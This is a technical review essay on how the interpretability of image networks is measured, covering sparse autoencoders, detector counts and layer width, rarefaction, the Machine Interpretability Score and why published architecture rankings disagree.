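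In simulations with ten random seeds, only the combination of sparse hidden variables and a ReLU output produced one variable per neuron, and did so slowly. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, sped this up. Two networks could therefore differ in how much their neurons mix variables because of their activation function, weight decay or training time. Zhou and Klindt show that sparse dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, can still recover sparse variables from neurons that mix them, under certain conditions. The theorems concern the best possible solution of a simplified classification task, so they provide little information about how much the neurons in a particular ResNet mix variables.

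The finding that learned directions are more interpretable than neurons is consistent with the rotation experiment, because Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's layer at random. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, are more interpretable than its neurons. Principal components also rotate the axes, but this rotation is fitted to the data.

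### What the autoencoder adds to the score

In their 2026 comparison of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues replaced neurons with the features of a TopK SAE trained on each model's last layer. Each SAE has ten times as many features as the layer has units, and $K = 38$ features are active on each image patch. Non-negative factorisation would not have worked on the layer's outputs without changes, since they can be negative (own inference).

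Even with identical settings, the average feature fires on 1.0% of patches in the smallest model and 0.5% in the other five (own calculation), because the smallest model has 3,840 features and the others have 7,680.

A more basic objection is that the score now measures the SAE as well as the model. Colin and colleagues checked three properties:

| Model | Variance reconstructed | Dead features | Features found again with a new seed | Click score, all features | Click score, refound features |
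|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 71% | 1.0% | 65% | 0.803 | 0.802 |
| ViT-B | 72% | 0.0% | 80% | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| CLIP | 73% | 2.5% | 50% | 0.797 | 0.764 |
| DINOv3 | 82% | 0.0% | 51% | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| DINOv2 | 80% | 0.0% | 84% | 0.710 | 0.698 |
| SigLIP | 90% | 0.0% | 77% | 0.714 | 0.743 |

Dead features, which never fire, are too rare to matter. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality can't explain why the two supervised models, ViT-S and ViT-B, score highest, because their SAEs reconstruct least accurately.

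That argument assumes that a better SAE yields more understandable features, but the opposite is possible. An SAE that reproduces only 71% of the variance may have kept the simple patterns and left the harder ones in the unscored remainder. Across the six models, reconstruction correlates at −0.76 with the click score and at −0.94 with the plausibility of people's descriptions (own calculation). Six models are too few to establish the cause, and ViT-S and ViT-B reconstruct equally well but differ by 0.057 on the click score. Still, the correlations are strong enough that reconstruction remains a possible explanation.

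The reconstruction figures also depend on channel scale. In an invented example, one channel holds 80% of a layer's variance, and the SAE reproduces it perfectly but captures half of the variance in the other channels. The SAE would then explain 90% of the total variance, but close to 50% if all channels were rescaled to equal variance. SigLIP's 90% may therefore not mean that its SAE captures more of what the model represents.

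For the seed check, Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE per model and counted a feature as refound if some feature in the new SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. This threshold is far above chance, as the best of 7,680 random directions would reach about 0.14 in these 768-dimensional layers (own calculation), but it allows directions to be almost 60 degrees apart, which are hardly the same feature. Keeping only refound features changes no model's score by more than 0.033, and both supervised models still score highest, but CLIP's lead over SigLIP shrinks from 0.083 to 0.021. Nobody has tested the second set of SAEs with participants, so it is unknown how much a model's score varies between seeds. The variation could be large for CLIP, because half of its features have no counterpart in the second SAE.

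Zimmermann and colleagues compared SAE features with original channels in an exploratory analysis using the MIS. The results differed between the two layers they tried, although they summarise them as showing "no systematic difference". In a GoogLeNet layer, the original channels averaged 0.912 and SAEs of two designs scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer, the original channels averaged 0.854, while SAEs with ten times as many features scored between 0.892 and 0.922 at eight levels of sparsity. The gain in ResNet-50 doesn't depend on picking the best sparsity level, because all eight scored higher than the original channels.

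These results suggest that an SAE helps mainly where the original channels are hard to interpret. The GoogLeNet layer's channels score 0.058 higher than the ResNet-50 layer's, but the SAE features of both layers score about 0.92. With only one layer per network, this could be a coincidence, or the MIS could have too little range left near the top of its scale to show a difference.

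## Does a wider layer have more detectors or only more chances to find them?

Each unit in a layer is a chance to match a concept, so a wide layer has more chances than a narrow one. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, VGG-16's has 512 and ResNet-152's has 2,048. Even if the units in all three were equally likely to match a concept, ResNet-152's layer would probably match the most concepts.

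How much width matters depends on which of four quantities a study reports:

- total detectors, the number of units that match a concept
- unique detectors, the number of different concepts those units match
- unique detectors per unit, the unique count divided by the layer's width
- the mean score per unit, such as the average IoU or MIS

Total and unique detector counts differ because several units often match the same concept. Bau and colleagues show two matching units for each of five concepts, including dogs and trains, in ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. ResNet's ten units have IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293, all above the 0.04 cut-off, so they add ten to the total but only five to the unique count. Across the object classes that ResNet-152 detects, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of detectors for a class and their average IoU, so classes with more detectors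 didn't tend to have much better ones.

### The expected number of unique detectors

Let $p_c$ be the probability that a unit gets the label $c$. Network Dissection gives each unit at most one label, so these probabilities add up to the share of units that are detectors. If the $N$ units in a layer get their labels independently, all of them miss concept $c$ with probability $(1-p_c)^N$. The expected number of unique detectors is therefore (own derivation)

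$$E[U_N] = \sum_c \bigl[1-(1-p_c)^N\bigr].$$

Ecologists use the same formula for the number of species in a sample of $N$ animals, as *The generalized Simpson's entropy is a measure of biodiversity* describes.

Suppose there are 100 concepts and a unit matches each concept with probability 0.005, so half of all units are detectors. The table shows the expected results at three widths (own calculations).

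| Width | Total detectors | Unique detectors | Unique per unit | Share of units that are detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 72 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 256 | 92 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The units are equally good in all three layers, but the widest layer has the most unique detectors and the narrowest has the highest ratio of unique detectors to units. The ratio falls with width because each extra unit is less likely to detect a new concept. The first unit adds 0.5 unique detectors on average and the 257th adds 0.14. The share of units that are detectors is the same at every width, as is any other average over units.

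Zhou and colleagues rank networks by the unique count because it reflects the variety of concepts, but acknowledge that it might favour large networks. They also publish the ratio. The two measures have opposite biases, which may help explain why ResNet leads on counts and VGG on ratios.

A wide layer can have many unique detectors even if most of its units are unlabelled. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the 0.04 cut-off. If 10% of 2,048 units were detectors, each equally likely to match any of 100 concepts, the layer would have about 87 unique detectors (own calculation). That is more than the 256-unit layer in the table has, although the wider layer's units would be only a fifth as likely to match a concept.

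The count also depends on how evenly the labels are spread. Suppose half the units are again detectors, but each unit has a 0.04 probability of detecting each of ten common concepts, and 90 rare concepts share the remaining 0.1 equally. The expected unique counts at the three widths are then 32, 49 and 91 instead of 72, 92 and 100 (own calculation).

Two layers of equal width can differ in unique detectors without differing in how well their units match concepts. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compares an ordinary ResNet-34 with one trained by the paper's method to have less redundant channels. The second network has more unique detectors in every layer. Width can't explain this gain, but fewer duplicate detectors could, even if no unit became easier to understand.

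When Zhou and colleagues retrained a scene-recognition AlexNet on ImageNet, the number of unique object detectors in the layer slowly fell, even though the layer kept its 256 units. Several units turned into dog detectors, so duplicates may also explain part of the drop.

In the example with 100 equally likely concepts, the unique count of a 256-unit layer has a standard deviation of about 4, so a gap of ten between two such layers could easily be due to chance (own calculation). But real units are not independent. A network may gain little from a second dog detector that copies the first, and if so, its unique count will be higher and vary less than the formula predicts.

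### The AlexNet width experiment

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width directly in a preliminary experiment. They widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on the scene dataset Places365. The wider network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but its conv5 had many more detectors, both total and unique. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

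Zhou and colleagues added a version that also tripled the width of the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. Its accuracy was about half a point higher than the standard network's, and they report many more unique detectors in all the convolutional layers. That wording may be loose, but if "all" includes the first layer, whose width didn't change, something besides width must have raised its count.

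In both versions, besides widening the layer, the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and fed the spatial mean of each conv5 channel straight into the class scores. This change alone could encourage detectors, because no later layers remain to combine channels into something more useful (own argument). A 256-unit network with the same pooling would have separated the two effects. Random variation between training runs is a less likely explanation, since three standard AlexNets trained from different starting weights ended with similar counts.

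The formula predicts this pattern for units of constant quality. With 100 equally likely concepts, widths of 256, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 give 72, 98, 99 and 100 unique detectors (own calculation). The experiment therefore doesn't show that individual units improve when a layer gets wider. With ten common and 90 rare concepts, the count would rise from 71 to 91 between 1,024 and 2,048 units, so the observed plateau suggests that few rare concepts were left to find.

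Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for why the number of concepts stopped growing. AlexNet may lack the capacity to separate more concepts, or more concepts may not help it recognise scenes. A third possibility is that the extra units detect things for which Broden has no suitable label (own argument).

Broden still has many concepts left to match. It contains 1,197, and the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16 matches only 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. But many of the remaining concepts may be too large, too small or too irrelevant to scenes for any unit to match. Units also detect things that are missing from the list. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which is hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than "chair". If such legs made up 3% of all chair pixels, a unit that marked only them could not reach an IoU above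 0.03 with "chair" (own calculation).

These explanations make different predictions about the extra units (own argument):

- If the task needs no more concepts, the extra units may duplicate existing detectors, and the total count will keep rising after the unique count stops.
- If AlexNet lacks capacity, many extra units will match nothing, and people won't understand them either.
- If suitable labels are missing, the extra units will also match nothing, but people will be able to describe them.

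Neither paper gives total counts for the layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units, and neither had people judge the unlabelled units. The nearly constant accuracy is weak evidence for the task explanation, because the 768-unit layer gained many concepts without improving scene recognition. However, removing the fully connected layers may have reduced accuracy and hidden a benefit from the extra concepts.

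### False matches in wide layers

Width also increases the number of false matches. If meaningless units get labels at the illustrative rate of 11.3%, 256 of them produce about 29 spurious detectors and 2,048 produce about 231. Removing duplicates would still leave about 29 and 210 unique detectors if the false labels are spread evenly over Broden's 1,197 concepts, because two units would rarely get the same label (own calculation). The number of spurious detectors keeps growing almost in proportion to the layer's width, even as the number of real ones levels off.

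This gives a rough check on the 11.3% figure. If it were right for AlexNet, and most units were meaningless, going from 1,024 to 2,048 units would add about 100 unique detectors by chance. Zhou and colleagues saw no significant increase, so the true rate is probably much lower. At a rate of 1.2%, chance would add only about 12 (own calculation). The check is weaker if false matches cluster on a few easy concepts, such as common textures, because the extra units would then mostly match concepts already counted.

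A researcher could use a permutation test to estimate how many unique detectors appear by chance, counting them in a shuffled layer of the same width. That count is only a rough upper limit on how many to subtract from the real layer's total, since some spurious labels will be for concepts that a real detector already covers.

### Rarefaction

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they compare the number of species in two places, because catching more animals turns up more species. Gotelli and Colwell say in *Quantifying biodiversity* that ecologists have not always appreciated how strongly sampling effort affects such comparisons. One remedy is rarefaction, which calculates how many species would be found in samples of equal size from each place.

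For a layer, this means imagining a random draw of $n$ of its $N$ units. Let $N_c$ be the number of units with label $c$. The draw misses that concept if all $n$ units come from the other $N - N_c$, so the expected number of unique detectors is

$$E[U_n] = \sum_c \left[1-\frac{\binom{N-N_c}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\right],$$

where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ units from $N$. Hurlbert gave this formula for species in 1971 in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*. Unlabelled units belong in $N$, because a draw can land on them. The calculation needs only the existing labels, so nobody has to run the network again.

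The table applies the formula to three invented layers. In layer A, 128 of the 256 units are detectors, and together they cover 72 concepts. Layer B has ten detectors for each of 100 concepts, and layer C has two for each of 90 concepts (own calculations).

| Layer | Units | Total detectors | Unique detectors | Unique per unit | Expected unique in 256 units | Expected unique in 128 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
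| A | 256 | 128 | 72 | 0.28 | 72 | 72 |
| B | 2,048 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.049 | 74 | 75 |
| C | 2,048 | 180 | 90 | 0.044 | 21 | 83 |

The two wide layers, B and C, score higher than A by raw count but look about six times worse by ratio. Rarefying to 256 units shows that A and B have nearly the same number of concepts and that C has far fewer.

The last column draws only from the detectors, so it measures variety separately from how often units match a concept. Few of C's units match any concept, but those that do are more varied than the detectors in A or B. A comparison of layers should report both versions, or it will confuse variety with match rate.

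Sample size also matters. According to *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients*, small samples mostly reflect common species, and gaps measured at different sample sizes can't be compared directly. The narrowest layer limits how many channels can be drawn from each layer. Plotting the expected count at every size up to that limit would be better than using one size, because two layers' curves can cross. *On species richness and rarefaction* describes equalising the samples' completeness instead of their size, which would help when one layer has many more rare concepts than another.

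No published interpretability study appears to have used rarefaction. Zhou and colleagues' released labels and code should make it easy to add to their comparisons. Rarefaction wouldn't predict what a narrower network would learn, though. A network with only 256 units in a layer may combine several concepts in one unit, whereas drawing 256 units at random from a wide layer leaves each unit unchanged (own argument).

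### Relative width and the Machine Interpretability Score

An average such as the MIS doesn't rise merely because a layer has more units. But the superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect wider layers to score higher, since a layer with more units has less need to mix several features in one unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on their 835 models. They measured each layer's width relative to other layers of the same type in the same network and sorted the layers into five bins. The table gives the correlations between this relative width and average MIS.

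| Layer type | Five bins, by rank | Five bins, by value | Single layers, by rank | Single layers, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The strong correlations behind the paper's heading "Wider Layers are More Interpretable" come from averaging thousands of layers into five points. For convolutional and linear layers, relative width accounts for 88% of the variation between these averages but only 7% of the variation between single layers. Five unrelated points would reach a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time (own calculations). The 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the unit scores all rise with the width of convolutional and linear layers, so the trend isn't due to a few exceptional units.

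Zimmermann and colleagues warn that depth may confound the result. Many convolutional networks get wider towards the end, and later layers score higher on average. Across single convolutional and linear layers, depth correlates with the MIS at 0.38. If width and depth correlated at 0.68, depth would account for all of the 0.26 correlation between width and the MIS. If they correlated at 0.5, a correlation of about 0.09 would remain after adjusting for depth (own calculation). These estimates assume straight-line relationships, which holds only roughly for depth because the average score falls and rises along the network.

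Comparing layers within the same block would mostly avoid this problem. In each block of a ResNet-50, the last convolution has four times as many channels as each of the two before it, at almost the same depth. Zimmermann and colleagues already have the scores for all three. The layers also differ in other ways, including filter size, so a difference in scores would not prove that width caused it.

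The weaker result for batch normalisation is puzzling if width itself has an effect. When a convolution feeds directly into batch normalisation, both layers have the same number of channels and should have the same MIS. The difference between the two rows must then come mostly from other layers, such as linear layers and convolutions in models without batch normalisation (own argument). Zimmermann and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

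In the Sparse Transformer experiment, the wider dense language models had higher description scores than narrower ones with the same number of layers, so the difference doesn't come from depth. This is consistent with the idea that wider layers mix fewer features in each unit.

### Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can make an SAE's dictionary as large as they like, so the counting problem is worse for SAEs than for a network's own layers. Colin and colleagues' SAE for their smallest vision transformer has 3,840 features, and the SAEs for the other five have 7,680. Suppose each feature had a probability of 0.0001 of matching each of 1,000 concepts. The smaller dictionary would then cover about 319 concepts and the larger ones about 536, even though their features were equally good (own calculation). Colin and colleagues don't rank the models by such a count, but anyone who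 did would first have to reduce the larger dictionaries to random samples of 3,840 features.

Picking the best feature for each concept introduces a similar bias. Suppose a concept appears in 50 images and every feature fires on a random 1% of images. In a dictionary of 768 features, the best one typically fires on four of the 50. With 7,680 features it fires on five, and with 76,800 on six (own calculation). A larger dictionary will therefore seem to contain slightly better detectors even if none of its features track a concept. Scoring the chosen feature on held-out images removes this advantage.

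Averaging over all features removes the advantage of having more chances, but dictionary size can still affect the result. If the number of features active at once stays fixed, doubling the dictionary halves the average activation rate, which changes the chance levels and ceilings of many scores. Larger dictionaries may also split a feature for dogs into features for different breeds (own argument). People might find the breed features easier to describe, but if the label set has only "dog", they would still count as one unique detector, and each would have a lower IoU with "dog" than the original feature.

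There is little direct evidence on how dictionary size affects average scores. Zimmermann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on one GoogLeNet layer and found average MIS values of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, close to the original layer's 0.912. They also varied the strength of the sparsity penalty, so the narrow range suggests that neither mattered much for that layer. The ResNet-50 SAEs that scored higher than the original channels all had the same number of features, so those results don't show whether a larger dictionary would score higher.

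## Do published rankings of architectures agree?

The four main comparisons of image networks cover different sets of networks, and where the sets overlap, the rankings sometimes contradict each other. The clearest case is GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. It ranks fourth of five by Network Dissection's count of unique detectors and first of 835 by the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

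| Comparison | Networks | Units scored | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 convolutional designs | All units of the last convolutional layer | Unique detectors | ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet |
| *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | 9 of several designs | 84 per network, drawn by layer first | Forced choice by people | About 80% for all, few significant gaps |
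| Zimmermann and colleagues | 835 of many designs | All non-constant units outside the first and last layers | MIS | About 0.80 to 0.91, GoogLeNet first |
| Colin and colleagues | 6 vision transformers | 545 to 1,305 autoencoder features per network, picked by importance | Clicks by people | 0.71 to 0.86, supervised ViT-B first |

### Detector counts in five networks

Zhou and colleagues compared ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, using versions of each trained on ImageNet, which shows mostly single objects, and on Places, a collection of scenes. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors, and they suggest this is because a scene contains many objects. They also conclude from the ranking of the architectures that deeper networks seem more interpretable.

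However, VGG ranks first if the count is divided by the number of units in the layer. It ranks above AlexNet and GoogLeNet on both measures, and its lead over them would remain after rarefaction to equal width (own derivation). VGG's layer is twice as wide as AlexNet's, so its higher ratio means that it has more than twice as many unique detectors. A random half of VGG's units would contain, on average, at least half of its unique detectors, which is still more than AlexNet has. GoogLeNet has fewer unique detectors than VGG even though its last block is wider, with 1,024 channels. The lead of ResNet and DenseNet over VGG might disappear after rarefaction, because their layers are about four times as wide as VGG's.

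Training can change the number of detectors as much as architecture does. Zhou and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels, for example to colour grey photographs or solve picture puzzles. Almost all used AlexNet's design. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and the colouring network, which received only grey images, had almost no colour detectors. A ranking of architectures therefore applies only to the training tasks in the comparison.

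### People's scores for nine networks

The nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some pairs differ in one design choice. One such pair is an ordinary ResNet-50 and a "robust" one, trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input images.

None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of these responses passed its quality checks. Many of them come from harder versions of the task or from tests with synthetic example images. The ranking with photographs is based on nine groups of 2,520 responses, or 22,680 in total (own calculation).

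The networks differed more with synthetic examples. The robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. A network's rank can therefore depend on how the experimenter illustrates its units, even when the task stays the same. The study left vision transformers out of the synthetic comparison because researchers have no generally accepted way to synthesise such images for them.

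### The machine ranking of 835 networks

On the MIS project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann and colleagues call the earlier human comparison a "noisy average over a few units".

GoogLeNet has the highest average score, 0.908. The highest among the more accurate networks is 0.904, for a ResNet-34, so GoogLeNet's lead is small. Zimmermann and colleagues scored every eligible unit, so the averages have no error from sampling units. But retraining the same design could give a different average, and the ranking doesn't show how much averages vary between training runs.

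The 835 networks are also far from independent, because many are versions of the same designs, such as ResNet-50s and ResNet-152s with different training recipes. Comparing the spread within each family to the gaps between families would show how much of the ranking reflects architecture (own suggestion).

The machine ranking agrees with the human data, but the published correlation of 0.98 exaggerates how well the MIS ranks networks. The comparison has 14 conditions because two of the nine networks were also tested on harder versions of the task. Scores are much lower in the harder conditions, so part of the correlation reflects task difficulty rather than differences between networks. Suppose nine ordinary conditions and five harder ones have average scores 0.15 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.03 within each group. A measure that detected the change in difficulty but could not rank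 networks would still reach a correlation of about 0.85 (own calculation with invented numbers). The observed 0.98 is higher, so the MIS probably does rank networks with some success, but a correlation over the nine ordinary conditions alone would be better evidence.

Judging by the order of the labels in the plots, GoogLeNet ranks first among the nine networks on three versions of the MIS (the average, the 5th percentile of the units, and a harder task with less extreme queries), while ResNet-50 ranks third by the average but sixth on the harder task. GoogLeNet's first place is therefore more stable than the order of the networks below it.

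### Why GoogLeNet's position changes

Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet-152 first and GoogLeNet fourth by detector count, but GoogLeNet scores higher on the MIS than several versions of ResNet-152. Both results can be correct, because the detector count rises with the variety within a layer, while the MIS rises with the clarity of each unit.

A layer of clear detectors for different dog breeds could have an MIS close to 1 but only one unique detector if the concept list contained only "dog" (own example).

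Some of GoogLeNet's units are better suited to the MIS than to the detector count. Zhou and colleagues show one unit that responds to both horses and dogs and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. In the forced-choice task, someone could learn to look for a four-legged animal for the first unit and a smooth white shape for the second. Network Dissection would match the first unit to either horses or dogs and count the rest of its response as error.

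The studies also examine different layers. Zhou and colleagues use only the last convolutional layer, whereas the MIS average covers nearly the whole network. Average MIS drops in the last tenth of a network's depth, so an architecture with an unusually good or bad final layer could rank differently in the two studies.

The training data differ as well. All 835 networks in the machine comparison were trained on ImageNet, at least in their final stage, and the MIS uses ImageNet images. Zhou and colleagues include networks trained on scenes and test them on Broden, which has labels for many parts of a scene. A unit that detects bedroom lamps is useful to a scene classifier and easy to match in Broden, but ImageNet may contain fewer images that show such lamps clearly (own argument).

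Width can explain part of ResNet's lead in the detector count, but not why GoogLeNet trails VGG, because GoogLeNet's layer is wider. To find the main cause of the conflict, an experimenter could compute the MIS and the detector count for the same final layers of the same trained networks. If GoogLeNet still ranked first by MIS and fourth by detector count, the difference between the two measures would be enough to explain the conflict.

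### Averaging over units or over layers

Two studies can agree on every unit's score and still rank networks differently if they average the scores differently. Suppose network A has a layer of 64 units that score 0.95 and a layer of 2,048 units that score 0.80. Network B has two layers of 512 units each, one with units that score 0.93 and the other with units that score 0.76. Network A ranks higher if each layer counts equally (0.875 against 0.845), but network B ranks higher if each unit counts equally (0.845 against about 0.805).

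| Average | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Over all units | 0.805 | 0.845 |
| Over layers | 0.875 | 0.845 |

Architecture B scores 0.04 higher than A when every unit is weighted equally, but A scores 0.03 higher when every layer is weighted equally. Almost all of A's units are in its lower-scoring layer, so that layer largely determines A's average over units.

The gap between the two averages has a simple form. Let layer $l$ have $n_l$ units with an average score of $s_l$, and let $\bar n$ and $\bar s$ be the means of these quantities over the $K$ layers. Then (own derivation)

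$$\frac{\sum_l n_l s_l}{\sum_l n_l} - \bar s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n,s)}{\bar n}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(n,s) = \frac1K\sum_l (n_l-\bar n)(s_l-\bar s).$$

A network's unit average and layer average are equal if width and score are uncorrelated across its layers. If the wider layers score higher, the unit average is higher. In network A, the covariance between width and score is −74.4 and the mean width is 1,056, so the unit average is lower than the layer average by 74.4/1,056, or about 0.07.

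The human study estimates the layer average because it samples layers first, while Zimmermann and colleagues report the unit average. Both choices are reasonable. The unit average measures how understandable a randomly chosen unit is, and the layer average weights every stage of processing equally. But the layer average depends on what counts as a layer. If one study scores a convolution and the normalisation after it, and another scores only the convolution, that stage gets twice the weight in the first study.

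### Leaving out constant units

The constant units that Zimmermann and colleagues exclude make up more than 1% of the units in 89 of the 835 networks.

If constant units counted as 0.5 and a network's other units averaged 0.85, the network's mean score would fall by 0.0175 with 5% constant units and by 0.035 with 10% (own calculation). The larger drop is nearly a third of the gap between the best and worst of the 835 networks.

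Excluding constant units can raise a network's average score even if none of its remaining units has become clearer. Suppose two networks start with the same mixture of clear and muddled units, and training makes some of the muddled ones constant in only one of them. That network's average rises because those units no longer count towards it (own argument). Publishing the share of constant units beside the average would let readers see when this might matter.

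### Choosing features by importance

Colin and colleagues pick the features that matter most for classifying 559 shared images. Each image comes from a different broad category, so ImageNet's many dog breeds don't dominate the selection.

A ranking can also reverse depending on whether all features are scored or only the most important ones. Suppose two models each have 7,680 features. In model C, the 500 most important features score 0.85 and the others 0.65, while in model D every feature scores 0.75. C averages higher on the important features (0.85 to 0.75), but D averages higher over all features (0.75 to 0.66, own calculation).

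The important features are the right ones to study for explaining the model's ImageNet decisions, but the result may not carry over to other uses of the same model. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned images and may have features for printed text or artistic styles that matter little for classifying ImageNet photographs. The autoencoders, the classifiers and the 559 images also all come from ImageNet, which could favour the two supervised models because they learned to recognise labelled categories of this kind (own argument).

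A score can also count either each feature once or each selection once. Each model has 1,677 selections, so the average feature is selected 3.1 times in CLIP and 1.3 times in ViT-B (own calculation). If CLIP's most frequently selected features were also its clearest, counting each selection once would give it a higher score than counting each feature once.

### Averages and units near chance

In the networks with the most variable MIS, a cluster of units near chance lowers the mean, although the main cluster resembles that of other networks. The mean and median can therefore rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose 71% of network E's units score 0.90 and the rest score 0.55, while every unit of network F scores 0.85. F has the higher mean (0.85 against 0.80), but E has the higher median (0.90 against 0.85; own calculation). Zimmermann and colleagues rank networks by the mean, and Colin and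 colleagues report medians, so a group of units near chance would lower a network's score in the first study but could have almost no effect in the second.

Some of the units that score near chance may not be features at all. The four networks with the widest spread of scores are three versions of ResMLP and one GMixer, which use neither convolution nor attention. They combine information from different patches through layers whose inputs and outputs are positions in the image. Zimmermann and colleagues show one of the lowest-scoring units from each of these networks, and three of the four units come from such layers. If the scorer treated each output as a unit and averaged it over the channels, the unit would represent a position, or a mixture of positions, with all kinds of content mixed together. People would then have no reason to find a theme in the images that activate it most (own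 argument).

In these networks, averaging over units can give a very different score from averaging over layers. In a ResMLP with 384 channels and 196 patches, each block has three linear layers, with 196, 1,536 and 384 outputs. The first mixes patches and has only 9% of the outputs, but it counts for a third of the layer average. If its units scored 0.55 and all the others 0.90, the unit average would be 0.87 and the layer average 0.78 (own calculation). Neither average would show that the whole deficit came from one type of layer.

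Scores also differ much more within a network than between networks. The 42 lowest-scoring units that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with people had an average MIS of 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50, compared with 0.99 for the 42 highest. The gap within GoogLeNet, 0.36, is more than three times the gap between the best and worst network averages. Someone who wants understandable units may gain more by choosing them carefully within one network than by switching to a higher-ranked network.

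### The power of the human comparison

By its own calculation, the nine-network study needed 86 units per network to reliably detect a gap of 10 percentage points, but it used 84 so that the trials divided evenly among participants.

That design would often miss smaller gaps. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the pilot, a single test at the 5% level would detect a true gap of 3 points about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 390 units per network (own calculation).

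The plan also allowed for up to five significance tests, but nine networks form 36 pairs. The study corrects for multiple comparisons with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value. At that threshold, the chance of detecting a 3-point gap falls to about 3%, but the chance for a 10-point gap is still about 87% (own calculation, with a normal approximation). A finding of no significant difference is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of scale but weak evidence against a modest one.

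Colin and colleagues ran a pilot on 80 DINOv2 neurons to decide whether to test more units or test each unit more often. They drew smaller samples from the 80 and compared each sample's average with the full set's. The averages for samples of 60 had a standard deviation of 0.006, which they take as a sign that testing more units quickly gives a stable result.

The pilot's figure is too optimistic for a whole network, because each sample contained three quarters of the units it was meant to predict. The published standard deviations are consistent with sampling without replacement from units whose scores vary by about 0.10. For 60 units drawn from a much larger population, the standard error would be about 0.013, twice the pilot's figure (own calculation). Testing more units is still good advice, because repeating trials on a chosen unit makes its score more precise but can't show whether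 the unit is typical.

The main experiment followed this advice. Of the roughly 13,400 responses analysed, 4,470 were written descriptions. The other 8,900 or so were clicks, about 1.5 for each of the 5,895 features (own calculation). That is enough clicks to compare models, but far too few to tell which features within a model people understand.

### Supervised and foundation models

The comparison of six transformers includes two trained on labelled images, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on large datasets for general use. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone.

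| Model | Click score, RISE | Click score, HSIC | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B ranks first whether the heatmaps are made with RISE or HSIC, and people's descriptions of its features agree most. But its lead over the best foundation model is 0.063 with RISE and only 0.014 with HSIC. ViT-S scores about the same as CLIP and DINOv3 with RISE and lower than both with HSIC. This is good evidence that these foundation models are less interpretable than ViT-B, but much weaker evidence that they are less interpretable than supervised models in general.

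Participants' confidence can't replace a test of their understanding. They were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, but they clicked least accurately on those features and agreed least about what the features represented.

Colin and colleagues report highly significant differences from ViT-B ($p$ < 0.001). Those tests cover the features of six trained models, but they don't show whether the result would hold for other supervised models, because the study includes only one supervised model of the same size as the foundation models. If the type of training made no difference, that model would still rank first of the five by chance one time in five (own calculation). A much better test would compare several supervised and self-supervised models with the same architecture and training images.

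MIS results for CLIP's training method are mixed. Judging again by the order of the plot labels, the supervised ViT-B/32 scores higher than its CLIP version, which agrees with the click scores. For ResNet-50, however, the CLIP version has the higher average MIS (own reading). Colin and colleagues argue that foundation-style pretraining is the common factor behind the lower scores. The ResNet-50 pair suggests that the effect of this pretraining could depend on the architecture, although the MIS also covers different layers and scores the original units instead of autoencoder features.

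### Accuracy and interpretability

The studies seem to disagree most about whether more capable networks are harder to understand. Zhou and colleagues' ranking of the five networks by detector count roughly matches the networks' ranking by ImageNet accuracy. The nine-network study finds no relation between accuracy and human scores with photographs, and Colin and colleagues call the two uncorrelated. Zimmermann and colleagues report that more accurate networks have lower scores.

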